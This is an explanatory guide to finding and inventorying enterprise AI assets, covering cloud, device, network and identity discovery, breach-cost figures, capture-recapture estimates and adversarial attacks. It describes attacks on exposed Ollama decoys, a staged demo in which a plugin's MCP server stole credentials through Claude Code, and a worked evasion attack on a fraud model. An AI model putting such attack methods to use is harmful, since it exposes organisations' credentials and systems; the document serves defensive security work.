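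The Bedrock probe scanned 31 available models in AWS's Sydney region and identified four as active. When the software compared its findings with the register, it flagged a fine-tuned classifier running in production that nobody had registered. The model had no recorded training data origin, risk classification or owner.

The classifier was called "acme-custom-classifier-v1", and the organisation was "Acme Financial Services Pty Ltd". Acme is a common name for invented companies, but Bandara and colleagues never say that they invented this one. They describe the setting as a "representative enterprise workspace" and as live, with production AI systems. It could be a real company under a false name, but a demonstration environment seems more likely, because "acme" also appears in the storage bucket names and the workspace's identifier. If so, whoever built the environment probably decided which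 model to leave out of the register.

In either case, the test shows that software with read-only access can compare a listing with a register and flag the difference. It cannot show how many assets such software typically misses, because nobody independently counted the AI systems in the workspace. The researchers acknowledge that results from one workspace may not apply elsewhere. They also don't define "active". If it means that applications called those four models, the other 27 show why a catalogue makes a bad inventory, but if it refers to a status in the listing, the number is weak evidence of use.

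The software's main discovery method is instead to read traces, the step-by-step records of requests that developers collect on platforms such as LangSmith to debug AI applications. This method may be more useful than the test suggests, because traces can reveal systems that nobody declared. Developers often set up tracing for their own convenience without thinking about the security team. In the April run, however, the Bedrock probe found the unregistered classifier. The LangSmith probe read 2,847 traces and found unmasked personal data and an application that used the model name "gpt-4o-latest". Such a name can point to a new version at any time, which would make the inventory's version field out of date even if nobody changed the application.

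An application that nobody connected to a tracing platform leaves no traces there, so Bandara and colleagues go too far in claiming that this approach eliminates unknown AI systems.

### How AI-SPM products collect data

Commercial AI-SPM software automates much of this search. An administrator gives the product a role that can read each account. The product then requests the control-plane listings on a schedule, reads any logs the customer has switched on, and scans the repositories, images or disks it can access. It matches the results using the cloud provider's resource identifiers. ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI discovery*, for example, describes identifying AWS assets by their Amazon Resource Names. Findings without a resource identifier, such as a line of code, are harder to match and often produce duplicates.

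Products use different sources. According to Microsoft's *AI security posture management*, Defender for Cloud discovers AI in Azure OpenAI, Azure Machine Learning and Amazon Bedrock, and also scans source code and container images. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* covers models, agents, endpoints and training datasets in AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and connected business software, and also tracks AI software packages. ServiceNow reads from several cloud AI services through connectors that an administrator sets up.

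A product that finds AI assets by reading logs also misses whatever those logs leave out. Cyera, which sells data security software, needs Bedrock's prompt and response logging for its AI discovery. Installing Cyera's access role does not turn this logging on, so the customer has to do it by hand in every relevant region. ServiceNow's *Configure CloudTrail and CloudWatch in the AWS Console* likewise has the customer set up logging for Bedrock agents. Akto's *Vertex AI* describes a connection that reads logs from custom models deployed on Google's platform but does not support Google's own models, such as Gemini. An organisation that built its assistant on Gemini could install that connection correctly and still receive no data about the assistant.

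"Supports Google Cloud" could mean several things, so before buying a product, a team should ask which of the five sources it reads on each cloud and which logs the customer must provide.

### Accounts, regions and permissions

Even a good scanner misses assets in accounts it does not cover. Large organisations usually manage their cloud accounts through a central group, which AWS and Google Cloud both call an organization. Some accounts are outside this group because they came with an acquired company or a developer opened them with a payment card. Google Cloud can collect logs from every project in an organization, but this does not cover projects outside it. The finance department may know about such accounts before the security team does, so invoices and expense claims are worth checking.

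An inventory can omit whole regions without anyone noticing. Each Bedrock list request to AWS covers one region, and the AI Trust OS probe covered only Sydney. A developer may choose a distant region because a new model became available there first, then leave an agent running where nobody else expects one. The team should query every region its accounts can use, including those it believes are unused. AWS can also process a request in a different region from the one that logged it, so the log is a better guide to where data went than the listing is.

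Missing permissions can leave an inventory incomplete, and they are the easiest cause to overlook. AWS returns an "access denied" error when a credential lacks permission to list models, but a script that ignores the error may report zero assets. AWS has a ready-made read-only policy that covers all Bedrock resources, but the team needs separate permission to list SageMaker AI endpoints. On Google Cloud, the ordinary Logs Viewer role lets a user see administrative changes but not the model calls in the default log store. Someone with that role could find no calls and conclude that nobody uses AI.

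The remedy is to record what happened to each query as well as the assets it found. The shop's record might look like this.

| Account | Region | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Ireland | Bedrock listing | Three assets |
| Production | Sydney | Bedrock listing | No assets |
| Analytics | Ireland | SageMaker AI listing | Access denied |
| Analytics | Ireland | Log of agent calls | Switched on last week |
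| Acquired company | All | All | Not connected |

Only the second row supports a finding of "none", and only for assets that a Bedrock listing can show. The analytics account needs a new permission and a few more weeks of logs, and the acquired company's account needs someone with the authority to connect it.

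## Finding unofficial AI on devices, networks and bought software

Searching the company's cloud accounts won't turn up a coding agent on a laptop or an assistant built into software the company buys. Suppose a developer at the online shop has installed a coding agent, someone in marketing has let a meeting-notes service read the company calendar, and a data scientist has put an open-weight model on a rented server that nobody else knows about. Each leaves a different trace, so the team needs to use several methods to find them all, and to ask suppliers and staff what they use.

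### Sensors on devices

Many companies already run a security sensor, a small program that watches for malware, on their laptops and servers. Newer sensors also look for AI in running programs, browser activity, editor extensions and configuration files, and report the tool, device and user. A list of installed programs misses most of this AI on laptops, as it does on cloud servers. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026) points out that a chatbot in a browser tab installs nothing, and that an MCP server is usually added as an entry in a configuration file.

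The walkthrough describes a product from the security company Bitdefender that recognises more than 50 agents and more than 70,000 skills, which are packages of code that extend what an agent can do. Two copies of the same agent can have very different abilities depending on their skills. The product also records which databases and services a tool is connected to, but not the data that passes through those connections. It covers only Windows devices. Falcon Guardian, a competing product from CrowdStrike, also covers macOS and Linux.

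A sensor can't report on a device where it isn't installed, such as a contractor's laptop or an employee's own phone. It also works best on tools its maker already knows, which are unlikely to include a home-made agent. CrowdStrike (2026) says Falcon Guardian also finds "previously unknown" agents, but doesn't say how many it misses. The shop's developer used a well-known coding agent on a company laptop, so a sensor should find it easily.

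### The 18,000 agents

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reported that an unnamed Fortune 500 customer of CrowdStrike switched on agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 AI agents active on its devices, of which it had approved 300. The agents included the coding tools Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro. CrowdStrike opened its launch of Falcon Guardian that September with this case, but would not say how many of the other 17,700 agents were shadow AI.

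The answer could be far below 17,700, because "one agent" can mean a product, a copy of that product on one device, or a single running session. If a company approves one coding agent and 5,000 developers install it, the approval list gains one entry, but a sensor that counts copies reports 5,000 agents, all of them legitimate. In March, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that its sensors had detected more than 1,800 distinct AI applications across its customers, but nearly 160 million instances of them.

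CrowdStrike also told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research it did not identify. At that rate, this customer's 18,000 agents would imply 200 employees, far fewer than a Fortune 500 company has. Either the two numbers measure different things, or CrowdStrike chose a customer with unusually few agents for its opening slide, which seems less likely.

The 60 to 1 ratio can't be applied to other companies because it comes from one customer, which the vendor picked for a sales presentation and whose size nobody has published. A team that wants its own ratio should count products and copies separately, then compare its approvals with the product count if it approves products, or with the copy count if it approves copies.

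### Network and name-lookup records

Before a device contacts an online service, it looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. A company can log these lookups, along with the connections that pass through its network equipment, and compare them with a list of names that AI services use. The company then learns which device contacted which service, when, and often how much data the device sent. This works for every device on the company network, including those without a sensor, and it identifies the AI traffic that organisations would separate out under NIST's draft.

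The shop can also use the records to check its cloud search. If a developer's laptop keeps contacting Amazon Bedrock but the logs for the shop's AWS accounts show no matching calls, the developer may be using an account the shop doesn't know about.

Encryption hides most of the rest, so the team can see that someone used a chatbot, but not what they typed or whether they had signed in with a company account or a personal one. Some browsers also encrypt DNS lookups and send them to an outside service, and a laptop on home broadband may bypass the company's network. A model that runs on the laptop contacts no AI service once someone has downloaded it. AI in bought software is hidden because the employee's device contacts the vendor's usual address, and the vendor's servers then call the model.

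### Delegated access to company accounts

When the marketing employee clicked "Allow", the meeting-notes service received a token that lets it read the calendar without the employee's password. This exchange uses a standard called OAuth, and the company's identity system records each grant. An administrator can list the applications, the employees who approved them and each application's permissions, which can go straight into the inventory. For tools that use OAuth, this makes it the most informative of the methods.

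Reco, which sells software for finding AI tools, recommends starting with access grants that show 60 or more days of activity, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* (2026). That is a sensible starting point, but a week-old grant that can read every mailbox deserves attention before an old one that can read only a single calendar.

A grant doesn't necessarily show that an application uses AI, and an application the company approved years ago may have added a model since. Some AI tools need no grant. An employee can upload a file by hand, and an agent that controls the employee's browser can use anything the employee is already signed in to.

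Reco's own findings from August 2026 suggest that many such tools go unapproved. *The State of Agent Security 2026* (Reco, 2026) reports that four in five AI tools operate with no IT oversight, based on anonymised data that Reco's platform collected at 62 large enterprises in financial services, healthcare, retail and consumer goods, and telecommunications. "Oversight" here means approval by an IT or security department, which only 20% of the tools had, according to *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026).

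This is a share of tools, so it doesn't necessarily mean that four-fifths of AI use is unofficial. A browser extension that one person tried once may count as much as an assistant that 10,000 people use every day. Reco also already monitored the systems of the 62 companies, which may differ from companies that never bought such software.

Reco found that 79% of all online business applications were authorised, so these companies do have an approval process, but staff seem to be using AI tools without going through it. However, SC Media notes that Reco's AI count includes browser extensions and MCP servers. Few companies approve browser extensions one by one, with or without AI in them, so the kind of software Reco counted may explain some of the gap in authorisation rates between AI tools and other software.

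Reco also reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size companies. But it describes its platform sample as large enterprises, so it is unclear which companies that number covers.

### Scans from outside

The data scientist's rented server has no sensor and no grant, and the shop doesn't pay for it directly. The team may still find it by scanning from the internet, as an attacker would. A scanner tries the ports at an address, the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections, and checks whether a model server responds. The model-serving program Ollama uses port 11434 and requires no login by default, so one request can return the list of models on the machine.

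*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and another study that counted 152,137 over 362 days. The second number is cumulative, so it includes servers that were online only briefly. A company that scans once a quarter will miss many such servers.

The main difficulty is knowing where to look. A scan finds a server's address but doesn't identify its owner, and a server that someone rented with a personal card may have nothing linking it to the shop. The team can scan the addresses it controls and search Shodan for the shop's name and web domains, but it should not probe other people's machines. These searches will also miss a model server behind a firewall and any agent that only makes outgoing connections, such as the developer's coding agent.

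Scanning from inside the company network is also worthwhile. Reco examined 500 published MCP servers and found that just over a quarter opened a network connection point, and half of those required no login. An employee who installs one of these may let colleagues, or an intruder already on the network, use its tools.

### What reached four decoy servers

Elzer and colleagues measured what happens to an exposed, unattended Ollama server. They built a honeypot, a decoy that has no legitimate users and records everyone who contacts it. It returned believable replies without running a model, using delays based on timings from a real Ollama server, and advertised models that didn't exist.

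The researchers wrote two versions of the decoy. The simpler one gave fixed answers, while the other kept track of what each visitor had done and could do easy sums and repeat a phrase on request. They placed one of each on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and on a university network. All four used Ollama's default port and required no login. They ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026.

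The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. That averages about 870 requests per decoy per day, but a few addresses sent much of the traffic. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, while the typical address sent two or three.

| What the request was for | Requests |
|---|---|
| Information about the server or its models | 230,841 |
| An answer or an embedding from a model | 56,063 |
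| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting a model | 3,983 |

Most prompts were trivial, such as asking for 7 times 8, and were probably automated checks for a working model. Some of the traffic came from research scanners like Shodan's, so not all 290,887 requests were attacks.

The attacks among them were real, though, and many targeted the machine instead of the model. Some visitors entered file paths in place of a model's name to try to reach cloud credentials and private login keys. Others tried to make the server fetch data from an internal cloud address that provides credentials to programs on the machine. Some sent code to mine cryptocurrency. One changed a model's instructions to make it ask users for a Bitcoin donation, and others offered the model tools for reading and writing files, apparently hoping to use it as an agent.

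Nobody could break into the decoys, so the study counts attempts but doesn't measure how often they would succeed. It also covered only Ollama, so it is a poor guide to the risks of the shop's fraud model. It does show that strangers can find a server like the data scientist's even if nobody has advertised it. Once the team finds the server, it should check which credentials are on it before assessing the model. It should also check whether Ollama is linked to a paid cloud model, because the decoys received thousands of requests for such models, and on a real server the account owner would pay for them.

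### AI features in bought software

The team still won't have found the assistant that a vendor added to the shop's scheduling program last month. It can use procurement records to identify vendors and ask each one whether its product uses a language model, whose model it is, what data it receives, whether it can take actions, and whether the customer can switch it off. Asking only when the contract is signed isn't enough, because vendors add features between renewals. Vendors often publish a list of the outside companies that process their customers' data, and if a model provider appears on it, the team has good reason to ask again.

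Expense claims cover tools that employees bought themselves, but not free ones. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) recommends checking these claims for unbudgeted AI subscriptions, alongside network, browser and sign-on records.

A staff survey can find AI use that none of these records show, such as a chatbot on a personal phone. Questions about tasks ("How do you summarise long documents?") work better than questions about AI, because people don't always recognise a built-in feature as AI. Employees who expect punishment will leave things out, so an anonymous survey should get franker answers. However, the team will then learn only that a tool is in use somewhere, not whom to list as its owner.

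### Agents that never touch a company device

CrowdStrike would put much more weight on the first of these methods. When it launched Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike (2026) said, "The endpoint is the control point for AI agent security". In the security industry, an endpoint is a device such as a laptop or server, not the address of a model.

The argument for putting a sensor on the machine where an agent runs is that the agent opens files, runs commands and uses credentials there, even if its reasoning comes from a remote model. The sensor can connect a prompt to what happened next. In a CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, Claude Code installed a plugin that set up a local MCP server, which then stole credentials every time the agent used a tool. Nobody had manipulated the model, so a product that only inspected prompts would have missed the plugin. CrowdStrike staged the demonstration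 and sells this kind of product, but the reasoning is right for agents on laptops.

It fails for agents that run somewhere else, as the shop's own cases illustrate.

| Agent | Device sensor | Network records | Identity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a company laptop | Finds it | Find it if it uses an online model | Find it if it has access to company accounts |
| Refund assistant in the shop's cloud account | Finds it only if its server has a sensor | Find it only if the shop logs its cloud traffic | Show the "refund-svc" identity, but not that AI uses it |
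| Agent built inside a vendor's sales software | Misses it | Show only visits to the vendor | Find it only if it connects to the shop's other systems |

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told Columbus that the same logic applies to cloud workloads, the programs that run on cloud servers. A sensor could therefore find the refund assistant if the assistant's server can run one, but not the third agent, which runs on machines where the shop can't install anything. CrowdStrike acknowledged in its March announcement that "Agents do not only stay on the endpoint", and it sells separate discovery for agents in services such as Salesforce Agentforce and ChatGPT Enterprise.

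The device is the best place to find agents that run on machines the company controls. To find agents that run elsewhere, the team needs to check the vendor's administrator console and the identity records, and search known cloud accounts.

### What unofficial AI costs

Vendors of discovery tools often justify the price by saying that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a data breach. The figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations that had suffered breaches. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with high levels of shadow AI, compared with $4.07 million at those with little or none.

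In the same report, breaches that involved a shadow AI incident cost $4.63 million on average, $190,000 more than the average for all breaches (IBM rounds the difference to $200,000). This is smaller than the headline figure, which compares organisations by how much shadow AI they had, whether or not it played any part in the breach.

The latest report, from July 2026, covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). Emerging Europe gives the report's shadow AI figures, which can be compared with the second figure from 2025.

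| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of breaches involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Difference | $0.19 million | $0.40 million |

On this measure the gap roughly doubled. Anyone who set the new $400,000 against the old $670,000 would wrongly conclude that it had shrunk.

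Neither figure establishes that shadow AI caused the extra cost. An organisation with scattered data and weak oversight would probably have more shadow AI and also take longer to contain a breach, even if the AI didn't cause the delay. IBM analysed each cost factor in isolation, so its results can't separate these explanations. Long investigations may also find more shadow AI than short ones, which would make expensive breaches more likely to be classified as shadow AI breaches.

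Ponemon chose organisations by judgement instead of at random, and estimated their costs from interviews instead of accounts. It also draws a new sample each year, so part of the jump from 20% to 43% could come from different companies, or from companies that looked harder for shadow AI. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the data can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. A security team still has good reasons to look for unofficial AI, but the study doesn't justify promising the finance department a saving of $670,000.

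### Employee privacy and bans

Most of these methods monitor employees, some much more closely than others. Bitdefender's product records which AI software is present and its configuration, without reading prompts or chat histories. Falcon Guardian can link a user's prompts to the actions that followed. This helps after a break-in, but it could also let a security analyst read what an employee asked a chatbot about an illness or a dispute with a manager.

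A team can build an inventory from configuration data without reading prompts. It can then inspect prompts only during investigations, with rules about who may read the results and how long the company keeps them. The law may require similar limits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars employers from collecting more personal data than they need for their purpose, and in Germany works councils have a legal say over software that can monitor staff. Telling employees what the sensor collects also has a practical benefit, because the team will depend on them for honest survey answers.

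The usual objection to banning AI tools is that employees will carry on with personal accounts and phones, where the company can see even less. This is plausible because they still have to do the work the tools helped with. Rules can also move AI use elsewhere inside the company. The Hacker News gives the example of someone who downloads a local model because they were told not to send company data outside.

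The objection that bans push employees to personal accounts is often stated more confidently than the evidence supports. SC Media cites a 2024 report by the security company Cyberhaven, which found that most employees who used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini at work did so through personal accounts. The finding doesn't show that bans caused this. A company can't easily tell from its own records either. If traffic to chatbots falls by 90% after a ban, employees may have stopped using them or switched to their phones, and the network log would look the same in both cases.

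An anonymous survey before and after the ban would be a better test. Until a company has run one, it is safer to block the specific tools that pose a serious risk, offer an approved alternative for the same work, and investigate a sudden fall in recorded AI use.

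## Merging the findings and estimating what was missed

The shop's team now has log entries, device reports, access grants, invoices and lines of code. Each is an observation, meaning one source's record of something it detected. Many observations are about the same systems, and a single asset can produce a dozen, so the team has to group them by asset before it can count the assets.

### Matching records to assets

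NIST's *Specification for Asset Identification 1.1* (Wunder, Halbardier and Waltermire, 2011) defines matching as deciding whether two or more descriptions refer to the same asset, but leaves the rules to toolmakers. The shop can write its own rules, starting with the most specific identifiers.

| Identifier | What a match establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's resource identifier | Same cloud resource | May change when someone deletes and recreates the resource |
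| Key | Same credential | Several programs may share it |
| Service identity | Same account | Several programs may run under it |
| Network address | Same machine or network at that moment | Addresses move between machines |
| Model-file hash | Same model file | Ten servers may run copies of one file |

Usually, only a matching resource identifier is enough by itself to show that two findings describe the same asset. A matching network address is weak evidence unless the observation times also match. A matching hash identifies the model but not the server, so if ten endpoints serve the same model, the inventory should have one model entry linked to all ten.

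Wunder and colleagues sketched one way to reduce the guesswork, in which a scanner reports both its own identifier for a machine and the one an earlier scanner assigned. The shop can similarly label each service identity with the name of the code repository that uses it, which lets it match a line of code to a log entry exactly.

*Discovery finds AI observations; operations must reconcile the inventory* (2026), an unsigned practitioner guide, gives a rule for the rest. If an observation's stable identifiers match one existing asset, the software links them. If they match none, it creates an entry that still needs an owner, and if they match several, a person decides. Product names and web domains count only as supporting evidence. The team should keep the original identifiers and the reason for each match so that it can undo a mistaken match.

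### One false merge and one false split

Suppose a refund assistant and a script that summarises customer complaints for managers both call a model under the identity "refund-svc". The matching software attributes every call in the audit log to the assistant. After the merge, the script has no entry of its own and appears to have the assistant's owner and approval, although nobody has reviewed it. BankInfoSecurity's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026) points out that shared keys cause the same problem. The team might notice that the calls come from two network addresses, but the lasting fix is to give each program its own identity.

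The practitioner guide gives an invented example of the opposite mistake. An employee uses Claude Desktop, an AI application, to review supplier contracts. A device sensor finds the application and an MCP server that can read local files. The identity system lists an access grant, the network log shows traffic to an approved service, and a code scan finds a connection to the contract store. None of these four entries looks alarming separately, but together they show an agent that handles confidential contracts and can read more of the laptop than its approved purpose requires.

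A software maker can also break the matching by changing its product without warning. Canale and Soulis found that their detector reported traces of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent on a machine where it wasn't installed, because the version of Copilot built into a code editor had started using the same folder.

### The registry gap

Once the team has merged its observations, it can compare the set of discovered assets, D, with the set of assets in the official register, R. The registry gap is D \ R, the discovered assets that are not in the register.

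The registry gap is the number of assets that the searches found but the register doesn't list. Suppose the searches found 150 assets, the register lists 100, and 85 appear in both. The gap is 150 − 85 = 65. Subtracting the register's total from the search total gives 50, which is too low because the searches missed 15 registered assets. That method works only if the searches found every registered asset.

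CrowdStrike describes a customer that had 150 agents in its inventory when CrowdStrike found over 500. The inventory therefore missed more than 350 agents, and could have missed all of those found if none of them were listed. Many organisations would struggle to make this comparison. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that the company Strata commissioned, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents, and another 32% had records that were not real-time.

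In the shop's case, 15 registered assets are missing from the discovered set. This opposite difference, R \ D, has several possible explanations:

- someone retired the asset and never updated the register
- it runs so rarely that the logs cover no active period
- it sits in an account, or on a device, that no source covers
- a source failed, or lacked permission to see it
- discovery found it under another name

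The team should check the last possibility before the others, because one failed match adds an asset to both differences. If a developer recreates an endpoint, the old identifier looks like a missing asset and the new one looks like an unofficial asset. Pairing the two identifiers shrinks both differences without a search for an owner.

Some software, such as that of Bandara and colleagues, automatically adds the assets it finds to the register. It marks each new entry "pending review" and prompts an administrator to check it, but the gap between discovered and registered assets appears to be zero before anyone has approved the new entries. The team should therefore compare discovered assets with reviewed entries only.

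### Estimating the total from overlap

The registry gap includes only assets that at least one source found. To estimate how many assets every source missed, the team can use capture-recapture, a method for estimating wildlife populations. A biologist catches, marks and releases some fish, then catches a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the lake's fish.

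Suppose the shop's 150 assets came from two sources. Audit logs found 120 and network records found 90, with 60 in both. The audit logs therefore found 60 of the 90 assets in the network records, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all assets, then 120 is two-thirds of the total:

120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The two sources list 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 distinct assets, so about 30 remain unseen. Multiplying the number of assets found only in the audit logs by the number found only in the network records, then dividing by the overlap, gives the same answer: 60 × 30 / 60 = 30.

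The formula becomes unstable when there is little overlap, and divides by zero when there is none. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, described in *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Here it makes almost no difference, giving 179.5. The usual 95% range around that figure is about 161 to 198, so even if the method's assumptions hold, the number of unseen assets could be from 11 to 48.

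### When the estimate goes wrong

The method has four assumptions.

**The population is fixed.** No asset appears or disappears between the two searches. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* met this condition easily because it counted deaths, which stay in the population once they have occurred. AI agents can leave the population, so both sources should cover the same weeks. If the audit logs cover March and the network records cover June, an agent that ran only in March cannot appear in both, and the estimate will be too high.

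**The estimate assumes that the matching is correct.** If the team misses 10 of the 60 matches, the estimate rises to 120 × 90 / 50 = 216. If it instead adds 10 false matches, the estimate falls to about 154. Both sources must also count the same thing, so the team cannot match a list of products against a list of installed copies.

**The sources are independent.** An asset's presence in one source does not make it more or less likely to be in the other.

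**Every asset has an equal chance of detection.** A source may miss many assets, but it must not systematically miss one kind.

AI assets are likely to break the last two assumptions. A customer-service assistant that runs all day will turn up in almost any search, while a script that calls a model once a month may escape them all. Suppose the shop really had 300 assets, 100 of them busy and 200 quiet:

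| | True number | In audit logs | In network records | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy assets | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Quiet assets | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| All assets | 300 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

The bottom row contains the same numbers that gave an estimate of 180. The busy assets inflate the overlap, which makes each source look more thorough than it is. The team would believe it had missed 30 assets when it had missed 150.

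Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answers, 100 and 200. But the team would first have to know which difference between assets matters. The second estimate also rests on only four matches, so one more match would cut it from 200 to 160.

This has happened with real data. According to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026), Lawrence and Giles used the overlap between search engines in 1998 to estimate the size of the indexable web, and warned that their figure was a lower bound. When Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data in 2004, allowing for some pages being easier to find than others, their estimate was roughly 2.5 times as large.

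The formula can also overestimate the total when the two sources cover different places, as a cloud audit log and a laptop sensor do, because few assets appear in both. It makes more sense to estimate cloud assets and laptop assets separately, using two sources for each group that could each have found any asset in it.

The estimate excludes assets that neither source could ever find, such as an agent inside a vendor's sales software. Adding more sources of the same kind doesn't fix this. *Exposed by Design* (2026) pooled eleven sources to find MCP servers on the public internet and confirmed 640, while the internet-scanning company Censys estimated more than 21,000. Neither figure includes servers that run only on someone's own machine, which may be the majority.

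The 15 registered assets that no source found provide an easy check on the estimate. Any that are running belong to the unseen group. Finding ten running would be consistent with an estimate of 30 unseen assets, but finding 40, which would be possible only in a company with a longer register, would show that the estimate was too low.

### The closest published test

No published study appears to have applied overlap estimates to an inventory of AI assets. The closest work, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), used them to count actions missing from agents' logs.

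Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system that kept a true count. Two kinds of activity log passed through relay programs, which the test shut down for 15 to 45 seconds during each run. A third record came from the final state of the data the agents had changed. With all three, the estimate's 95% range contained the true count in 269 of 277 valid runs. Another 23 runs broke technical rules, mostly on timing, and counting them as failures gives 269 of 300.

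Without the record of the final state, the range contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. The estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. The same outage had stopped both activity logs, so their overlap was little help in estimating how many actions were missing from both.

In separate tests with simulated losses, Theodoro made some actions invisible to every log by letting the agent bundle them into scripts that the logs recorded as a single call. The range then contained the true count 76% of the time. When the logs were somewhat more likely to lose actions that the final state also hid, the rate dropped to 19%. The output gave no warning in either case, so Theodoro recommends checking the assumptions by reviewing how each log works.

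The study used one test system, and actions are easier to match than assets because software can give each action an exact identifier. Its most useful lesson for an inventory is to combine sources that miss assets for different reasons. For example, an audit log and a code search are a better pair than two logs from the same network equipment. If two sources depend on each other, the team can merge them into one before estimating, as *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* did with two sets of official death records.

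A cautious team will report "at least 150 assets, and probably 180 or more". The team has good reason to keep searching if it estimates that many assets were missed, but a low estimate is not a good reason to stop.

### How the inventory goes out of date

Even a complete inventory starts going out of date immediately, and short-lived agents are the hardest to keep track of. In Canale and Soulis's tests, a scan missed an agent that had run for five seconds and exited, as any periodic scan would. Another agent called a model every ten seconds and closed its connection after five seconds. Of 40 scans at random times, 15 detected it. At that rate, five random scans would have about a 90% chance of detecting the agent at least once, but only if they ran while it was working.

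Regular schedules can make this worse. When the researchers scanned the same agent at nearly the same points in each test, one set of five runs missed it every time because the scans kept falling between its connections. Varying the scan times avoids this. The team needs continuous logs to catch agents that last only seconds.

Other assets stay in place, but their entries become wrong when a provider replaces a model version, an administrator grants an agent a new permission, or an owner leaves the company. A scheduled scan will eventually catch some of these changes, but the team can respond sooner if certain events trigger a check.

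| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| The company opens or acquires a cloud account | Every region and source in that account |
| Someone creates a key, service identity or access grant | Which program uses it and what it can reach |
| A developer or provider changes a model | Version, origin and earlier test results |
| Someone adds a tool, MCP server or permission | The agent's links to data and actions |
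| An owner leaves or changes jobs | Every asset under that person's name |
| A vendor adds an AI feature | The product's data access and approved use |
| A failed source starts working again | The period it missed |

### Measuring completeness and age

The simplest measure of completeness is the number of assets found divided by the estimated total, here 150 / 180, or 83%. This measure is only as accurate as the estimate. If the shop actually had 300 assets, completeness would be 50%.

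Reporting coverage is less ambitious than estimating what was missed, and easier to defend. The team can report what share of company laptops sent data this week, which cloud accounts it scanned, and when each source last worked. Without this information, a broken sensor looks like progress, because the number of unofficial tools detected falls when data collection stops. Bandara and colleagues' software records every discovery run, including those that find nothing new.

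The team can measure discovery speed as the median time between an asset's deployment and its discovery. The deployment date is often available from the control plane or code history. But the median leaves out the worst cases, because assets that nobody has found yet have no discovery date. A team that finds obvious assets within a day and never finds the rest would still report a median of a day or less.

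Planting test assets lets the team measure its detection rate directly, without assuming that its sources are independent. Someone outside the discovery team can deploy 20 harmless assets, such as a small model on an ordinary server and a script that calls a model once a week, and record when the searches find each one. If the searches find 12 within a month, the one-month detection rate for those kinds of asset is about 60%.

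## Adversarial attacks: which assets are exposed and how

Once the shop's team has merged its findings, it can start to classify its assets. A model's exposure to adversarial attack depends mainly on what an attacker can reach. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by the capabilities they need, such as control of the training data or the model's parameters, or the ability to send the model queries. Their March 2025 taxonomy is still the latest final edition. In November 2026, they published a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December, which according to NIST (2026) focuses on attacks on agents.

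| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What the organisation loses | Where the inventory shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs to a running model | Correct decisions | Input sources, network exposure |
| Poisoning | Data that the model learns from or retrieves | Correct behaviour, sometimes only on chosen inputs | Origin, and links to everyone who can edit the data |
| Extraction | Many of the model's answers | Secrecy of the model | Network exposure, outward channels |
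| Privacy attacks | The model's answers, preferably with scores | Secrecy of the training data | Network exposure, outward channels, link to the training set |
| Malicious model file | A file that the organisation will load | Control of the machine | Origin, model version and hash, permissions |

Three of the models differ on almost every row: the fraud classifier that the shop's data scientists trained on past orders, the rented language model behind the shop's refund assistant, and the open-weight model on the data scientist's server.

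### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a model gives the wrong answer, while the model itself stays the same. A thief with a stolen card might order a cheaper item or choose a different delivery time to get past the fraud check. Written as a formula, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

maximise error(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

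Here x is the original input, y is the correct answer and f is the model. The limit ε is the largest change allowed in any one feature. For photographs, researchers usually set ε so low that people can't see the difference. For an order, ε is better understood as the most a thief can change a detail and still receive the goods.

Suppose the fraud model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each of 100 features by a weight and adds up the results. It blocks any order that scores above 2. Every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and the thief can change each feature by at most 0.05. The best attack lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative ones. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but together they lower it by

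100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

An order that scored 2.3 now scores 1.8 and goes through, but the shop still blocks one that scored 2.8, because its new score is 2.3. The attack changes the decision only if the original score was no more than 0.5 above the threshold. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05. A model can therefore do well on noisy data and still fail against an attacker who chooses the direction of every change.

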